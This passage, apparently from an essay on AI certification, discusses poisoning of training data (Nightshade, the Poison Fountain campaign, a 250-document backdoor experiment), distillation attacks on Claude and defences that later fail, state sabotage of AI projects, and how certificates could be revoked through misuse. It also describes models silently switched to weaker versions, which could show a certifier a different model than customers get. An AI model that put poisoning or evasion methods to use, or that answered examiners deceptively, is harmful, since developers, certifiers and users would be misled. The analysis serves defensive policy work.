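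Shan and colleagues also tested countermeasures. The two best filters found 47% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. Removing everything they flagged reduced the attack's success by less than 5%, because plenty of altered pictures remained. The researchers acknowledged that a developer might do better with a filter built specifically for Nightshade, but they didn't test one. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists protective changes to artists' pictures among the defences that passed their first tests and later failed against opponents who adapted. The paper doesn't mention Nightshade, but Nightshade has the same weakness, because a developer can keep improving its filters after copying a picture and the artist can't update that copy.

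The Poison Fountain campaign has a broader aim. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes The Register, reports that people who work in the industry are asking website operators to add links that feed poisoned data to AI crawlers. The insider who told The Register about the project wanted to remain anonymous because they work for a large US technology company. The campaign was inspired by the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Red Hot Cyber reports that the organisers have no faith in regulation and believe that only sabotage can halt AI.

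That experiment doesn't show that the campaign will work, because the campaign's text would have to get past a developer's filters and the experiment's documents didn't. Developers can also collect the poisoned text and use it to build a filter. It isn't known whether the campaign has damaged any model.

False text can affect a chatbot without entering its training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a web page that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. That is too fast for training, so they had probably found the page through a live web search, which a perfect lineage record would not have revealed.

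People disagree about whether such campaigns are fair. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter compared the project to copy protection, since companies would get clean data only if they paid for it. Another replied that the campaign's website offers no such deal and simply describes AI as a threat. The comparison fits Nightshade better, because an artist can give paying customers the original picture. But neither project can control which developers it harms. If someone reposts an altered picture on a site that allows crawling, a developer who respects every opt-out could still train on it.

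### Developers and unauthorised distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, and of training their own models on the answers. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and says the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made similar accusations against six companies.

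A developer can try to make its model's answers less useful for training a rival's model while keeping them useful to customers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the developer's model, called the teacher, picks each token. The teacher normally favours the tokens with the highest probability. The new method also favours tokens that would make a student, meaning a model trained on the teacher's answers, worse at a chosen task. The developer doesn't know what the student will be, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in model. One setting controls the balance between the quality of the answers and the harm to the student.

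The method worked in Savani and colleagues' tests on school mathematics. A student trained on the teacher's answers did worse than if it had not trained on them, even though the teacher still answered 70% of the questions correctly. Making the teacher's answers more random had the same effect only once the teacher's score had fallen to 20%. But both models were small, with 7 billion weights in the teacher and 3 billion in the student, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept.

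Later tests were less encouraging. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that students did significantly better if the copier cleaned up the collected answers before training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained the student further, as a serious competitor probably would. They tried three strengths of the defence, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After the extra training, students exposed to the two weaker versions were almost as good as a student trained on normal answers. Only the strongest version did lasting harm, and no company could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance. The researchers doubt that a company would accept even a 10% loss.

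Javaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern when customers are shown only a summary of a model's reasoning, a defence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use. Their student models had at most 3 billion weights and studied only mathematics, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. The researchers see more promise in refusing requests in a few sensitive fields, such as cybersecurity, and in looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Such patterns are difficult to spot in time because the operators spread their requests over many accounts. Spotting them also wouldn't stop a competitor from buying records of other people's conversations, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that this is already happening.

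Some companies already alter what their models receive or produce. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, showed that the company's servers silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions. The leak does not show whether this defence worked. The US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options including less detailed reasoning, inconsistent style, and switching the suspect to a weaker model without notice.

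China's foreign ministry called the US distillation claims unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and its commerce ministry countered that the US had distilled Chinese models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* points out that distillation is a standard technique and isn't illegal in itself, so the legal argument is mostly about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies are also accused of training on other people's work without permission. Anthropic in particular can't easily dismiss that comparison after the *Bartz* settlement, though the comparison doesn't make fake accounts acceptable.

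Secretly altered answers could also mislead a certifier. Anthropic says the signs of a distillation campaign are a huge number of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities. An examiner who sends a model thousands of similar medical questions would look much the same. If the company's software mistook her for someone copying the model and switched her to a weaker one, she would be grading a model that ordinary customers don't get. She could register her account with the company beforehand, but then it would know when to supply its best model. A sensible precaution would be to register one account and send a small sample of the same questions through ordinary accounts.

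### Sabotage by states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give one country overwhelming power or to escape human control. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state has less reason to race for dominance if it expects sabotage.

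"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions against a rival's AI project. It starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or weights so that the finished model performs poorly. After that come open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. According to the paper, physical attacks are probably unnecessary because the less violent methods should be enough.

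This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that any state has sabotaged an AI project. Its main precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment. The closest thing to evidence about training data is DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl that found propaganda from two state-adjacent networks. But propaganda is usually meant to influence readers rather than degrade models, and a page in Common Crawl must pass a developer's filters before any model is trained on it.

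A weakness of the deterrence argument is that a threat deters only if the other side believes it, but covert sabotage works best when the victim never notices. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want states to make their readiness to retaliate widely known. They also observe that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which gives a saboteur cover. The same unpredictability could lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary failure, and perhaps to retaliate.

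Signed training records could help a developer tell sabotage from bad luck, because they would show whether someone had changed the data or checkpoints during the run. They wouldn't help against data that was poisoned before the developer collected it.

The ethical objection is more basic, because breaking into a company's computers is a crime in most countries, and a state that did it to a foreign developer could provoke the conflict it hoped to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that risk because they think an unchecked race would be worse. To reduce the risk, they suggest inspections that would let states distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. An AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project kept to agreed limits. They call this idea speculative. Each state would also first need to know what had gone into the inspecting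 model.

### Revocation as a weapon

Certification would make some kinds of sabotage easier. An attacker may need hundreds of documents that survive every filter to plant even a crude backdoor, but a rival might need only one to make a certificate false. Fairly Trained, for instance, makes no allowance for small amounts of unlicensed material. Suppose a certified music company trains on a stock library that accepts uploads from the public. A competitor could upload someone else's song under a false name, wait for the company to train on it, and then report it to the certifier. The company could lose its certificate even though the model would sound exactly the same.

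This hypothetical example shows why a public list of sources is useful to both defenders and attackers. If someone finds pirated songs in the stock library, other developers and their customers can check the list to see which models might be affected. The competitor can use the same list to choose a target. An entry such as "Common Crawl" doesn't help an attacker much, because most developers use it and contaminating it would harm them all. A small, named collection is a much better target. The most precise disclosures therefore help defenders most but also carry the most risk.

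A rival could also make an accusation without contaminating anything. For example, it could publish a positive result from the prompt-based test for an undeclared parent as proof of copying, although that test can also flag honest developers. A hospital might cancel its order before anyone checked the accusation.

Outsiders sometimes can't judge even a sincere accusation. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It describes this evidence but has published little of it, perhaps because publishing more would help the operators avoid detection. A certifier deciding whether to revoke an accused model's certificate couldn't rely on Anthropic's confidence alone, since Anthropic competes with all three companies.

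### Protecting certificates from misuse

Of the remedies below, only confidential inspection has a basis in the literature on sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues propose it for states, so applying it to certification is an inference. The other suggestions are also inferences.

Confidential disclosure to the certifier, which already addresses worries about trade secrets, would also hide the small collections that make the best targets. The developer would publish only a more general list, so authors and website owners couldn't check the full one themselves. The certifier could partly make up for this by answering specific questions, such as whether a developer had used a particular collection. It would need to limit how many questions anyone could ask, or a rival could reconstruct the list from the answers.

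Dated snapshots would settle some disputes quickly. If the developer deposits a hash of each dataset with the certifier before training, it can disprove a claim that it trained on a pirated song that someone added to the public copy later. If the song was already there, the snapshot would prove that the developer did use it. Revoking the certificate automatically would then reward the saboteur, so the certifier would need a rule for contamination that the developer could not reasonably have prevented. She could suspend the certificate and give the developer a deadline to remove the song and retrain the model, or to show that it had obtained a licence.

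Before acting on an accusation, the certifier should see the evidence, find out whether the accuser is a competitor, and hear the developer's reply. If she suspends a certificate in the meantime, the public register should show that the case is undecided. The developer should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. But if the danger is urgent, such as a medical model that recommends lethal doses, the certifier should suspend the certificate first and hear the appeal afterwards.

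A right of appeal would also give careless developers an excuse, because any company caught with pirated material could blame a rival. Records of each file's origin would help the certifier judge that defence. Sabotage would be a plausible explanation for a single song that a stranger uploaded a week before the snapshot, but not for ten thousand songs that an employee copied from a pirate site.
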